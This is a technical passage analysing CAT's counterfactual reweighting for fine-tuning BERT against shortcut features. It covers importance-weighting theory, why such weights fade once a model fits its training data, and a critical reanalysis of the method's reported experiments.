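The second departure is that CAT uses the highest class probability instead of the probability of the actual label. This makes no difference when the model classifies the original correctly and predicts the same label for the mixed version, but it makes a large difference when the model misclassifies the original. If the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.95 on the original and gives each of the two classes 0.50 on the mixed version, the ratio for the actual label is 0.05/0.50 = 0.1, while the ratio CAT uses is 0.95/0.50 = 1.9.

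This second change undoes the distortion that the first one causes. The highest probability is the same whichever label a review has, so in the example above every review gets a weight of 1.8, and the best prediction returns to 90%. Without the adversarial adjustment, the weight depends on the text, the partner and $\lambda$ but not on the label, so it changes how much each text counts without changing the proportion of labels for any given text.

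The ERM model gives all hundred Spielberg reviews a 0.9 probability of being positive, so it is equally confident about the ninety it gets right and the ten it gets wrong. Random partners make individual weights vary, but the two groups get the same weight per review on average, so the positive reviews still have nine times the total weight of the negative ones.

The adversarial adjustment does use the label, and it probably makes matters slightly worse for the ten. When the model classifies a negative review as positive, the second and third terms of the objective both push towards a mixture that the model classifies as positive with even more confidence. This raises the denominator and lowers the weight. For example, a rise from 0.90 to 0.98 gives a weight of 0.92.

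### Whether gradients pass through the weight

Because the weight depends on the model's own outputs, the same formula allows two different training steps. The trainer can treat the weight as a constant, recomputed for each batch, or differentiate through it, in which case the model also learns to make the weight smaller.

For a correctly classified original the weighted loss is $-c \ln c/\tilde{c}$. With a constant weight, raising $c$ by a small amount lowers this loss at a rate of $1/\tilde{c}$. With gradients passing through, the rate is $(1 + \ln c)/\tilde{c}$, and raising $\tilde{c}$ also lowers the loss, at a rate of $-c \ln c/\tilde{c}^2$. These are the rates for the two examples in the batch above:

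| | Confidences 0.95 and 0.50 | Confidences 0.60 and 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Push to raise $c$, ERM | 1.05 | 1.67 |
| Push to raise $c$, constant weight | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Push to raise $c$, gradients through the weight | 1.90 | 0.61 |
| Push to raise $\tilde{c}$, gradients through the weight | 0.19 | 0.48 |

Wang and colleagues' intuition for the weight is that CRM penalises low confidence on the mixed versions and discourages overconfidence on the originals. This fits only if gradients pass through the weight. If the weight is treated as a constant, no gradient comes from the mixed versions, and CRM pushes a correctly classified original towards confidence more strongly than ERM does whenever the model is more confident about the original than about its mixed version.

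Even then, it fits imperfectly. The extra pressure against confidence on an original is proportional to its loss, so it is weak for a correct prediction at 0.95 and much stronger for one at 0.60, where it halves the push to improve. The pressure does work as described when the model is confident and wrong, because the loss is then large.

If we leave out the adversarial adjustment and hold the denominator fixed, the best prediction for all hundred Spielberg reviews stays at 0.90 with a constant weight and falls to 0.85 when gradients pass through the weight. The predictions are slightly less confident, but the model still relies on the name.

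Because of the pressure on the mixed versions, CRM with gradients passing through the weight trains the model to be confident about an even blend of a positive and a negative review, whichever label it predicts. Mixup would train the model to give that blend a probability of one half.

Wang and colleagues do not state which computation they used. Their description of CRM as adjusting each example's loss weight suggests that the weight is a constant, while the intuition they give suggests the opposite. Their code would show which is right, but the page of the GitHub repository linked in the paper, ShiningLab/CAT, has only a notice from July 2023 that the code was under revision and would follow as soon as possible. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software repositories, lists the repository at 5.86 kilobytes with no programming language, whereas most of the group's other repositories contain Python.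 Anyone who wants to reproduce CAT has to choose between the two versions and should report which one they chose.

### Stability and variance

Wang and colleagues give two arguments for why the adversarial adjustment helps CRM. One is that it makes the estimate more stable. If the denominator gets close to zero, the weight becomes very large and the estimated risk can be arbitrarily far from the true risk. The third term of the objective raises the model's confidence on the mixed version, which keeps the denominator away from zero.

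They have some evidence for this. A version of CAT that leaves $\lambda$ at its random starting value gave less stable results, and sometimes did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. One example is the larger RoBERTa model on film reviews. With two classes, though, the highest probability never falls below one half and the weight never exceeds 2, so a vanishing denominator cannot explain that result. In question answering, where the denominator can become very small, they report the opposite problem, that training had difficulty converging when the lower limit on the weights was near zero. Weights fall below 1 when the model is more confident about the mixed version than about the original, which the third term promotes.

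If the third term pushed the model's confidence to 1 on every mixed version, every denominator would be 1 and each weight would equal the model's confidence on the original. The counterfactual would then have no effect on the weights, and the two examples in the batch would have weights of 0.95 and 0.60 whatever their partners were.

The other argument concerns variance and starts from a correct theorem. Importance sampling has the lowest variance when the proposal is proportional to the target distribution multiplied by the size of the quantity being averaged. Llorente and Martino derive this result and show that the variance falls to zero when the quantity never changes sign, as with a loss. For a Spielberg review with a predicted probability of 0.9 of being positive, the loss is 0.11 if the label is positive and 2.30 if it is negative. The ideal proposal would draw a positive label 29%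 of the time and a negative one 71% of the time. Every weighted loss would then equal the expected loss, 0.325, so a single draw would be enough to estimate it exactly.

Wang and colleagues argue that the adjustment moves $\tilde{c}$ in this direction. When the original has a large loss, they expect it to have low confidence and the adjustment to produce a mixed version with higher confidence. When the loss is small, they expect the mixed version to stay close to the original and have about the same confidence. Such weights make the weighted losses more alike, and in the two-example batch they shrink the gap between the losses from 0.46 to 0.29.

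Importance sampling reduces variance by drawing high-loss examples more often and giving each less weight to compensate, whereas CAT gives them less weight without drawing them more often. CAT's estimate is steadier, but it estimates a different quantity, in which high-loss examples count for too little. When a model relies on a shortcut, the examples that contradict the shortcut are the ones with high losses.

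### The causal claim

Wang and colleagues present CAT as a way to learn the causal effect of the input on the label, $P(Y \mid do(X))$, instead of the correlation $P(Y \mid X)$. In their diagram, a confounder $C$ influences two parts of the data, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which creates a spurious correlation between them. Intervening to set $X_2$ to a fixed value would cut the link from $C$ to $X_2$. They call this intervention do-calculus, although the term usually refers to Pearl's rules for working out the results of interventions. They propose mixing as a way to approximate the intervention. The mixed representation is meant to supply a new value of $X$ that does not depend on $C$.

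But the mixed representation depends on $C$, because a share $1-\lambda$ of it is the original. With $\lambda = 1$, only the partner remains, which is another training example. The confounder affected the partner too, so a shortcut and a label that occur together in the training data will also occur together in the partners.

Wang and colleagues cite *Learning Causal Effects via Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Jung, Tian and Bareinboim, 2020) as one model for their derivation. The method in that paper does estimate $P(Y \mid do(X))$ by weighting. Its algorithm takes a causal graph, which lists the variables and has an arrow from each cause to its effects. From the graph, it either derives a weight for each example or reports that the causal effect cannot be calculated from the available data.

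In the simplest case, the dataset records the confounder $Z$, and the weight is $P(x)/P(x \mid z)$. In the example of hospitals whose doctors start their notes with stock text, suppose half of the notes come from a specialist hospital, where 80% of patients have the condition and 90% of notes contain the text. In the other hospital, both rates are 10%. Within each hospital, the text is unrelated to the diagnosis, but in the pooled data, 73% of patients whose notes contain the text are ill. The text appears in half of all notes, so a note containing it gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 if it comes from the specialist hospital and 0.5/0.1 = 5 if it comes from the other one. After weighting, the text no longer predicts the diagnosis, because 45% of patients are ill whether or not their notes contain it.

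We need to know which hospital each note came from for that calculation. Jung and colleagues also handle cases with unrecorded confounders, but they still need the graph. Wang and colleagues suggest that $C$ might in practice be something like annotators' biases or the region where the data was collected. They do not identify or measure a confounder in any of their datasets, and the formula for the weight does not include one.

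Mixing can't separate a shortcut from the core feature either, since it blends everything in the two texts by the same proportion. In a simplified example, each review is represented by two numbers, one for its evaluative words and one for the name it mentions. A positive review that mentions Spielberg is (1, 1) and a negative review that mentions Seagal is (−1, −1). Mixing them with $\lambda = 0.4$ gives (0.2, 0.2). Suppose one model uses only the first number and another uses only the second, and each converts its number $s$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-3s})$. Both have a confidence of 0.953 on the original positive review and 0.646 on the mixed version, so both produce a weight of 1.48, even though one model ignores the shortcut and the other relies entirely on it.

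A different partner would distinguish the two models. Mixing the same original with a negative review that also mentions Spielberg, (−1, 1), gives (0.2, 1). The model that uses evaluative words falls to a confidence of 0.646 as before, while the model that uses names stays at 0.953. But a random draw will seldom find a partner that contradicts the shortcut, because such partners are rare when the shortcut is strong. When it does find one, CAT cannot detect this, and the model that uses names gets a weight of 1.

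Some later methods choose the partner deliberately. LISA, from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022), pairs examples with the same label from different domains (such as different hospitals), or with different labels from the same domain. It requires a record of each example's domain and, like mixup, trains on the mixtures with mixed labels. *SelecMix* (2022) looks for contradicting pairs without such a record. In its experiments, standard mixup, which does not select pairs, worsened generalisation in many cases, and *SelecMix* concludes that the choice of pairs is crucial.

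Even with well-chosen partners, mixing may not be the cause of LISA's gains. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* relays an argument by Damien Teney and colleagues that the gains may come from how LISA selects examples, which evens out the proportions of different kinds of example in the training data.

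## Theory of what weights can change in a trained model

Importance weights can even out the proportions of different kinds of example without any mixing. They are most likely to work when the trainer knows the shortcut in advance and can give every example exactly the weight it needs.

### A shortcut that holds in 950 examples out of 1,000

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, half of them positive, and the shortcut agrees with the label in 950, equally often for each label. To imitate data in which it agrees half the time, the trainer gives each of the 950 a weight of 0.5/0.95 = 0.526 and each of the other 50 a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10. Both groups then have a total weight of 500, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

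Such weights can change which feature the best model follows. Suppose the core feature matches the label 80% of the time, whether or not the shortcut does. Before weighting, when the two features disagree, the shortcut is right 19 times for every 4 times the core feature is right, so ERM follows the shortcut. After weighting, the core feature is right four times as often as the shortcut in these cases, so the best model follows the core feature.

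The cost is a smaller effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{950 \times 0.526^2 + 50 \times 10^2} \approx 190$$

Half of the total weight now rests on 50 examples, so any peculiarities they share have a large influence. If the shortcut agreed with the label in 990 of the 1,000 examples, the effective sample size would be about 40, and at 999 it would be 4. If they agreed in all 1,000, no weights would help, because the data would contain no example in which the shortcut and the label differ.

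### Models that can represent the true relation

Whether weights change the result also depends on the model. The points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) lie on the curve $y = x^2$. The straight line with the lowest average squared error on them is $y = 2x - 0.33$. If the first two points count ten times as much as the third, the best line becomes $y = 1.4x - 0.13$. No straight line passes through all three points, so the weights affect how large the error is at each one. A parabola can pass through all three with zero error, so the best parabola is the same under any positive weights.

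In 2000, Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed when weights are needed under covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. As *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) summarises his result, a model needs the weights only if it cannot represent the true relation, because without them it learns the best approximation for the training distribution. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) extends this result by proving that if the model can represent the relation, no method beats unweighted training by more than a constant factor.

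Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, shows both cases on one dataset, two interlocking crescents of points that no straight line can separate. With class weights of 10 to 1, logistic regression learned a boundary that favoured the more heavily weighted class and misclassified more of the other. A small neural network separated the crescents completely, whatever the weights.

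Shortcuts often fall outside Shimodaira's setting. In the example with the noisy core feature, the probability of a positive label given both features differs between the training data and the balanced world, so with unlimited data the weights would affect even a perfectly flexible model. But training sets are finite, and a large network can often reach an exact fit, meaning it classifies every training example correctly with a loss near zero. The weights then have little effect on the fit, as with the parabola.

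### The only exact fit within reach

Only one parabola passes through the three points, but a large network with more parameters than examples can fit its training data in many ways. Some of these fits rely less on the shortcut than others, and weights would still be useful if they could steer training towards those fits.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, studied whether reweighting examples can improve on ERM. They define generalised reweighting as any procedure that, at each step $t$, gives example $i$ a weight $q_i^{(t)}$, with the weights summing to 1, and then takes a step to reduce the weighted average loss. The weights may stay fixed or change during training. The definition covers ERM, importance weighting and methods such as Group DRO, which raises the weight of groups with high loss.

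Their argument is simplest for linear regression. The model predicts $\theta \cdot x$, where $\theta$ is a list of coefficients, and there are more coefficients than training examples. With squared loss and learning rate $\eta$, each step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\left(\theta^{(t)} \cdot x_i - y_i\right)x_i$$

The step adds some multiple of each training input $x_i$ to the coefficients. The weights affect the multiples, but they cannot add anything that is not a training input. After any number of steps, the coefficients therefore have the form

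$$\theta = \theta^{(0)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j x_j$$

for some numbers $c_1, \dots, c_n$. An exact fit requires $\theta \cdot x_i = y_i$ for every example, which gives $n$ equations:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j\,(x_j \cdot x_i) = y_i - \theta^{(0)} \cdot x_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

If the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, these $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns have exactly one solution. The weights do not appear in the equations, so any generalised reweighting that drives the training loss to zero arrives at the same coefficients as ERM from the same starting point.

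Two positive reviews illustrate this for a shortcut. Three numbers represent each review, one each for its evaluative words, the name it mentions and an incidental phrase. The first review is (1, 1, 0), the second is (1, −1, 1), and both have the label 1. Starting from zero, training can only reach combinations of these two inputs. The combination that fits both labels has $c_1 = 1/2$ and $c_2 = 1/3$, which gives the coefficients (5/6, 1/6, 1/3). The coefficients (1, 0, 0) would also fit both reviews, using the evaluative words alone, but they are not a combination of the two inputs, so training cannot reach them under any weights. If the second review counts ten times as much as the first, the name's coefficient is negative early in training but still rises to 1/6.

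The theorem assumes that the training loss reaches zero. Zhai and colleagues proved that it does if each example's weight converges to a positive constant and the learning rate is small enough. The weights must be positive because training does not push the model to fit an example with a weight of zero.

They also checked the result on six MNIST images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), using a linear model with 784 coefficients. ERM, importance weighting and Group DRO all reached zero training loss, and the differences between their coefficients shrank to zero.

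### Classification and the maximum margin

A classifier's log loss never reaches zero. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its coefficients always lowers the loss further, so they grow without limit. Only their direction affects which class the model predicts.

Daniel Soudry and colleagues showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that under gradient descent that direction approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This boundary does not depend on how the examples are weighted. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (a different team from the designers of CAT) explain why in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2022). Giving an example a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it three times, and extra copies of a point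 do not change its distance from a line.

The shape of the loss function shows how the influence of the weights fades. Let $m$ be an example's score, which is $\theta \cdot x$ with its sign chosen so that positive means correct. For large $m$ the log loss is about $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as lowering the score by 2.3, which is a big change early in training, when scores are around 1 or 2, but negligible once they reach 100.

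Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that a linear model converges to the max-margin classifier under any fixed weights between two positive limits. Their bound on the remaining distance to that classifier shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. Convergence is faster when the examples nearest the boundary have larger weights.

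Zhai and colleagues extended the result to weights that change during training. The direction of the coefficients still converges to that of the max-margin classifier, provided that it converges at all, the training loss goes to zero, and the weights stay above some positive level. For the two reviews above, this is again the direction of (5/6, 1/6, 1/3), so the name still has a fifth as much influence as the evaluative words.

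### Wide networks and weak regularisation

The coefficients of a very wide neural network change so little during training that a linear model approximates the network closely. Zhai and colleagues used this to extend the regression result to wide, fully connected networks trained with squared loss. If each example's weight converges to a positive constant, the difference between the outputs of the reweighted network and the ERM network on any new input shrinks to zero as the width grows. Their bound on this difference is proportional to the width to the power −1/4, so halving the bound takes a network sixteen times as wide.

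The same proof does not work for log loss, because the coefficients grow without limit and the linear approximation is no longer accurate. Regularisation prevents that growth. Its most common form, L2 regularisation, adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the coefficients or to their squared distance from the starting point.

With a penalty, the weights do affect the final model, but only slightly if the penalty is weak. For squared loss, Zhai and colleagues showed that if the regularised network still gets its training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of plain ERM by $O(\sqrt{\epsilon})$. For log loss, such a network classifies inputs the same way as a max-margin model wherever that model's margin is large enough. On the six digits, all three methods reached the same coefficients with a penalty of 0.1 and different ones with a penalty of 10, but the larger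 penalty also kept the training loss from reaching zero.

Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for ReLU networks of any width. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the margin approaches its maximum however the training examples are weighted. This result is weaker because two networks can have the same margin and still disagree about new inputs.

### Experiments on fading weights

Byrd and Lipton (2019) observed the fading before these proofs, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each from the CIFAR-10 dataset, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 in powers of two. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and tracked the share of test images it classified as dogs.

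In the early epochs this share followed the weights, but by the end, for most ratios, it was indistinguishable from the share without weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. Each prediction behind the first figure was a majority vote over nine seeds, which probably raised it.

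The result held when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images, so that the classes overlapped but the network could still fit every example. Removing examples of one class had a lasting effect, and weights did not undo it. This fits the theory, because removing an example changes the set of inputs that training can combine.

They also fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases. The weights' effect faded here too, but with the more extreme ratios the predictions took over 100 epochs to stabilise. Fine-tuning BERT normally takes three or four epochs, so the weights were still having an effect at the usual length of training.

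Vo repeated the cat and dog experiment in 2025 with 500 epochs, three seeds and ratios from 1:128 to 128:1. The share of images classified as dogs converged to one half by about epoch 230. Vo also trained models to distinguish animals from vehicles, using weights meant to correct the proportions of cats and dogs within the animal class. All the models scored about 50% on new images, including one whose training data needed no correction, so this test can't be used to judge the effect of the weights.

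Both studies weighted whole classes and measured how often the networks predicted each class, not how much they relied on a shortcut. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) measured worst-group accuracy. They fine-tuned pretrained networks until the training loss was close to zero, giving more weight to the rarer class. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended no higher than without weights. The same happened on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments and the shortcut is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues suspect that the networks overfitted to the few heavily weighted examples in the smallest group, such as blond men.

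### Ways to preserve the effect

Since the effect fades as training continues, one remedy is early stopping, or ending training before the model fits the data exactly. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With ERM, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and common from rare ones by step 150, but it needed 183 steps to tell the two rare digits apart. With weights, it learned all of these distinctions at about the same pace, with balanced improvement by step 70.

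One explanation of the pattern comes from a simplified linear model, in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. When common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, ERM learns to tell the common classes apart about $\sqrt{R}$ times sooner than the rare ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency make these times equal but don't change the model's final state.

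LaBonte and colleagues found that stopping training early, at an optimally chosen point, seemed to mitigate the collapse, but finding the point where worst-group accuracy is highest requires validation data with group labels. Zhai and colleagues report that in many real applications, reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ERM even with early stopping.

Strong regularisation also prevents an exact fit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They attribute the difference to the size of the coefficients, which only the L2 penalty limits. They also point out that the effect of a given set of weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, and that the theory of importance weighting gives no way to choose that strength. Vo found that the penalty restored the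 effect when the training data had equal numbers of cats and dogs, but made no difference when the numbers were unequal.

Another option is to train so few parameters that the model cannot fit everything. In last-layer retraining, the trainer keeps a finished network fixed except for its final linear layer and refits that layer on new data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed this case for two classes with bell-shaped distributions and squared loss. Let $\pi$ be the share of examples in the rarer class and $\delta$ the number of parameters per example. The weight on the rarer class that equalises the two error rates is

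$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}$$

The first term is the usual importance weight. If one example in five belongs to the rarer class and there are five examples per parameter, the usual weight is 4, but the formula gives a weight of 7. The required weight goes to infinity as $\delta$ approaches $2\pi$, which is 0.4 in this example. When $\delta$ is above $2\pi$, no weight can equalise the errors.

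Wang, Chatterji and colleagues changed the loss function instead, so that the weights still matter after an exact fit. Their polynomially tailed loss replaces the exponential decline of log loss with a slower one. For scores $m$ above a threshold $\beta$ it is

$$\ell(m) = \frac{1}{\left(m - (\beta - 1)\right)^{\alpha}}$$

and for lower scores it can be an ordinary loss. With $\alpha = 1$, multiplying the loss of a large score by 10 has about the same effect as dividing the score by 10. With log loss the weight subtracts a fixed amount, which becomes negligible as scores grow, whereas here the effect is proportional and lasts. They proved that gradient descent on a linear model converges to the direction that minimises $\sum_i w_i/m_i^{\alpha}$ among coefficients of a fixed size, which depends on the weights.

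For the two reviews with $\alpha = 1$, this direction gives the name a coefficient of zero if the second review has 2.25 times the weight of the first. The weights then remove this shortcut even after an exact fit, which they cannot do with log loss. But the coefficients of the evaluative words, the name and the incidental phrase are now in the proportion 2 : 0 : 1. Some of the reliance has moved from the name to the incidental phrase, which has half the influence of the evaluative words, up from two-fifths.

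The best weights for this loss can be much larger than importance weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues studied two clusters of points in a space with many more dimensions than examples, where one class has $\tau$ times as many examples as the other. The examples are nearly at right angles to each other, so each one's score depends mainly on its own multiple $c_i$ in the coefficients. Minimising the weighted loss makes $c_i$ proportional to the cube root of the example's weight. The smaller class therefore needs a weight of $\tau^3$ to have the same total influence as the larger one, which is 1,000 for an imbalance of 10 to 1. With weights of this size, the test error goes to zero as the dimension and the dataset grow at suitable rates, while the max-margin classifier's error stays above 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough.

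Their experiments with neural networks agree with the theory. They kept training after the networks reached 100% training accuracy, both on CIFAR-10 with ten cats for every dog and on a sample of CelebA whose four groups had 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 images. Weights had little effect with log loss but raised test accuracy with the polynomially tailed loss, and larger weights raised it further. The advantage over weighted log loss was as much as 9%. However, setting the weights on CelebA requires knowing each image's group.

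### What the theorems cover in paired CRM

Paired CRM is a form of generalised reweighting if the trainer treats its weights as constants. In classification tasks, these weights never reach zero, and dividing them by their sum makes them add up to 1.

The weights do not settle to constants, though, because CAT draws new partners and new values of $\lambda$ at every step. We therefore cannot use Zhai and colleagues' proof that the training loss reaches zero. But for a linear model with linearly independent inputs, CAT leads to the maximum-margin classifier, as ERM does, if three conditions hold: the training loss reaches zero, the direction of the coefficients settles, and every step uses the whole training set.

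The weights are also small enough for their effect to fade early. Once the model is confident about every original, the weight is roughly $1/\tilde{c}$, which for film reviews is between 1 and 2. A weight of 2 has the same effect as lowering the score by 0.69, and the score is 2.9 at 95% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%.

If gradients pass through the weights, the theorems no longer apply, because each step then also includes gradient terms through $c$ and $\tilde{c}$. In a linear model these terms are still combinations of training inputs, since a mixture of two inputs is itself a combination of them. But many combinations classify all the examples correctly, and the max-margin proof no longer establishes which one training approaches. In a deep network, the gradient at a mixed representation need not be a combination of the gradients at the two originals, so training may reach exact fits that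 ERM cannot.

Xu and colleagues studied a related case in which a separate small model produces the weights and is trained jointly with the classifier. They conjectured that the weights would at first be larger for examples near the boundary and then converge to the same constant for all examples, and they observed this in a small experiment. CAT's weights have no parameters of their own, so the comparison is only suggestive.

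Fine-tuned language models break several further assumptions. BERT is neither linear nor extremely wide, and its internal features change during fine-tuning. It starts from pretrained coefficients, but the proof for wide networks requires the last layer to start at zero and the other layers to start at random values. Fine-tuning usually uses the Adam optimiser or a variant of it, which adapts the step size for each coefficient, and *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* notes that Adam does not have the same bias as gradient descent. Fine-tuning also usually stops after a few epochs, while the theorems describe the limit as training continues forever.

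Without these assumptions, the weights' effect is not guaranteed to disappear, but it may disappear anyway. Byrd and Lipton saw it fade with Adam, and LaBonte and colleagues' pretrained networks lost the benefit of weighting when trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The length of training is probably the most important difference for CAT. Wang and colleagues trained their classifiers on 20 to 10,000 examples, few enough for BERT to fit exactly, but their training plots stop at epoch 18. BERT needed 100 epochs in the paraphrase experiment, so the weights could still be affecting the model at that point.

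### Two explanations for the same data

Weights that keep their effect must still favour the right examples. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that the training data alone cannot always determine which examples those are.

Their example has a label and two features, each of which is either 0 or 1. The training data pool two sources in equal parts, without a record of which example came from which source. Feature A matches the label in 75% of examples and feature B in 85%:

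| | B matches the label | B does not match |
|---|---|---|
| A matches the label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| A does not match | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Two different causal models produce exactly these numbers. In the first, A determines the label with 75% reliability everywhere. B is a consequence of the label and matches it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other, so B is the shortcut. In the second, B determines the label with 85% reliability everywhere. A is a consequence of the label and matches it 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other, so A is the shortcut. A method that uses only inputs and labels receives the same data in both cases, so it will produce the same model, apart from random variation, even though the two cases require different models.

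Lin and colleagues tested this with coloured digits. In one dataset the digit's shape is the stable feature and colour is the shortcut, and in the other the roles are reversed. At test time the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. These are the test accuracies:

| Method | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
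| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with the source of each example recorded | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from Failure gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. EIIL uses the errors of an ERM model to guess which source each example came from, then looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every guessed source. IRM does the same with the true sources. Of these four methods, IRM was the only one that did well on both datasets and the only one given information beyond the inputs and labels.

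Lin and colleagues showed that, for any training distribution of this kind, another causal model produces the same distribution with a different set of stable features. The stable features therefore can't be identified from the training distribution alone. A method can still succeed if it relies on an assumption that happens to be true, such as that the network learns shortcuts first, or if it uses extra information, such as when or where each example was collected.

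When a person edits an example but keeps its label, the edit provides information of this kind, because the editor has decided that the altered feature should not affect the label. CAT's mixed versions do not provide it, because apart from what BERT learned in pretraining, the weights in paired CRM depend only on the same inputs and labels that ERM uses. In the coloured-digit problem, a network trained from scratch with paired CRM would therefore treat colour the same way whether it was the shortcut or the stable feature.

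## Training experiments with counterfactual weights

The 2021 experiments show that CAT as a whole raised accuracy, especially when training data was scarce. They are weaker evidence about shortcuts, because Wang and colleagues took nearly all their test examples from the same source as the training examples, where a shortcut still works. The evidence on shortcuts is stronger for DynaCF, a 2026 method for a different kind of model, because its main benchmark includes cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

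### Results of the 2021 experiments

For the three classification tasks, Wang and colleagues trained on 10, 50, 250 or 1,000 examples per class and tested on 2,000 others. They averaged each accuracy over several runs, usually three to five. These are the results for the smaller BERT model:

| Examples per class | 10 | 50 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Answers, ERM | 61.02 | 66.39 | 70.07 | 72.33 |
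| Yahoo! Answers, CAT | 63.53 | 68.11 | 71.40 | 72.52 |
| IMDB, ERM | 73.28 | 78.03 | 82.38 | 85.88 |
| IMDB, CAT | 75.55 | 80.13 | 83.15 | 86.11 |
| SNLI, ERM | 42.68 | 57.62 | 70.17 | 77.16 |
| SNLI, CAT | 46.23 | 60.27 | 72.13 | 78.20 |

CAT had the higher average in 45 of 48 comparisons across two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa. The gains shrink as the data grows. On IMDB with 1,000 reviews per class, the gain is 0.23 points, or about five of the 2,000 test reviews.

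In question answering, the gains from CAT also shrank as the training data grew. Exact match is the percentage of answers that match a reference answer word for word. With a twentieth of SQuAD 1.1, CAT raised the smaller BERT model's exact match from 51.83 to 62.71. The gain was 2.08 points with a fifth of the data and 0.97 points with all of it, from 80.80 to 81.77.

Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to shortcuts, which they expect to do more damage in small datasets. But anything that reduces overfitting would also help most when data is scarce.

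Their other evidence for this explanation is also ambiguous. On IMDB, the gain with ten reviews per class grew from 2.3 to 4.5 points when they removed the attention mask, which tells the network to ignore padding. Removing the mask made the task harder without strengthening any shortcut. They also report larger gains on SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that look answerable but aren't. This holds with the full data (1.56 points, compared with 0.97 on SQuAD 1.1), but with a twentieth of the data the gain was smaller on SQuAD 2.0 (5.12 points, compared with 10.88).

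### The "on a bench" test

One experiment did change the label distribution between training and testing. Wang and colleagues built a training set of 100 SNLI sentence pairs with the phrase "on a bench", of which 80 were contradictions, 10 entailments and 10 neutral. Their test set had another 100 pairs with the phrase, of which 20 were contradictions, 40 entailments and 40 neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning of BERT reached an accuracy of 0.35, and CAT reached 0.48. Always answering "contradiction" would score 0.20, and always answering "neutral" would score 0.40.

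The difference is 13 test examples. If the two accuracies were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, and a 95% interval would run from just below zero to 27 points. Both accuracies come from the same test examples, which could make the comparison more precise, but that depends on how many examples only one model got right, which the paper does not report.

A bigger problem is that, as the paper describes them, every example in both sets contains the phrase. A feature that is always present cannot help a model tell one example from another. The label frequencies changed between training and testing, so ordinary fine-tuning would probably predict "contradiction" too often even if someone deleted the phrase from every sentence. Some longer phrases appeared in only some examples. Sentences with "a man sits on a bench" were all contradictions in training, but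 83% of them had other labels in the test. The experiment can't separate reliance on such phrases from a general preference for the most common label.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a more informative design. In its occupation task, 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals in the training data are men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut to tell the two labels apart. Reference models trained on balanced data show how well a model does when the shortcut is useless.

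### Extra updates and missing controls

Wang and colleagues tested a reduced version of CAT that leaves the mixing coefficient at its random starting value but keeps the weights. On SNLI with ten examples per class, it scored 44.37, achieving about half of CAT's gain over ERM. When trained on a twentieth of SQuAD 1.1, it scored 63.90, higher than the full method.

The experiments did not include a version of CAT without the weights. If the trainer treats the weights as constants, setting every weight to 1 would turn CAT into plain ERM with two updates per batch. That comparison would then have separated the effect of the weights from the effect of extra training.

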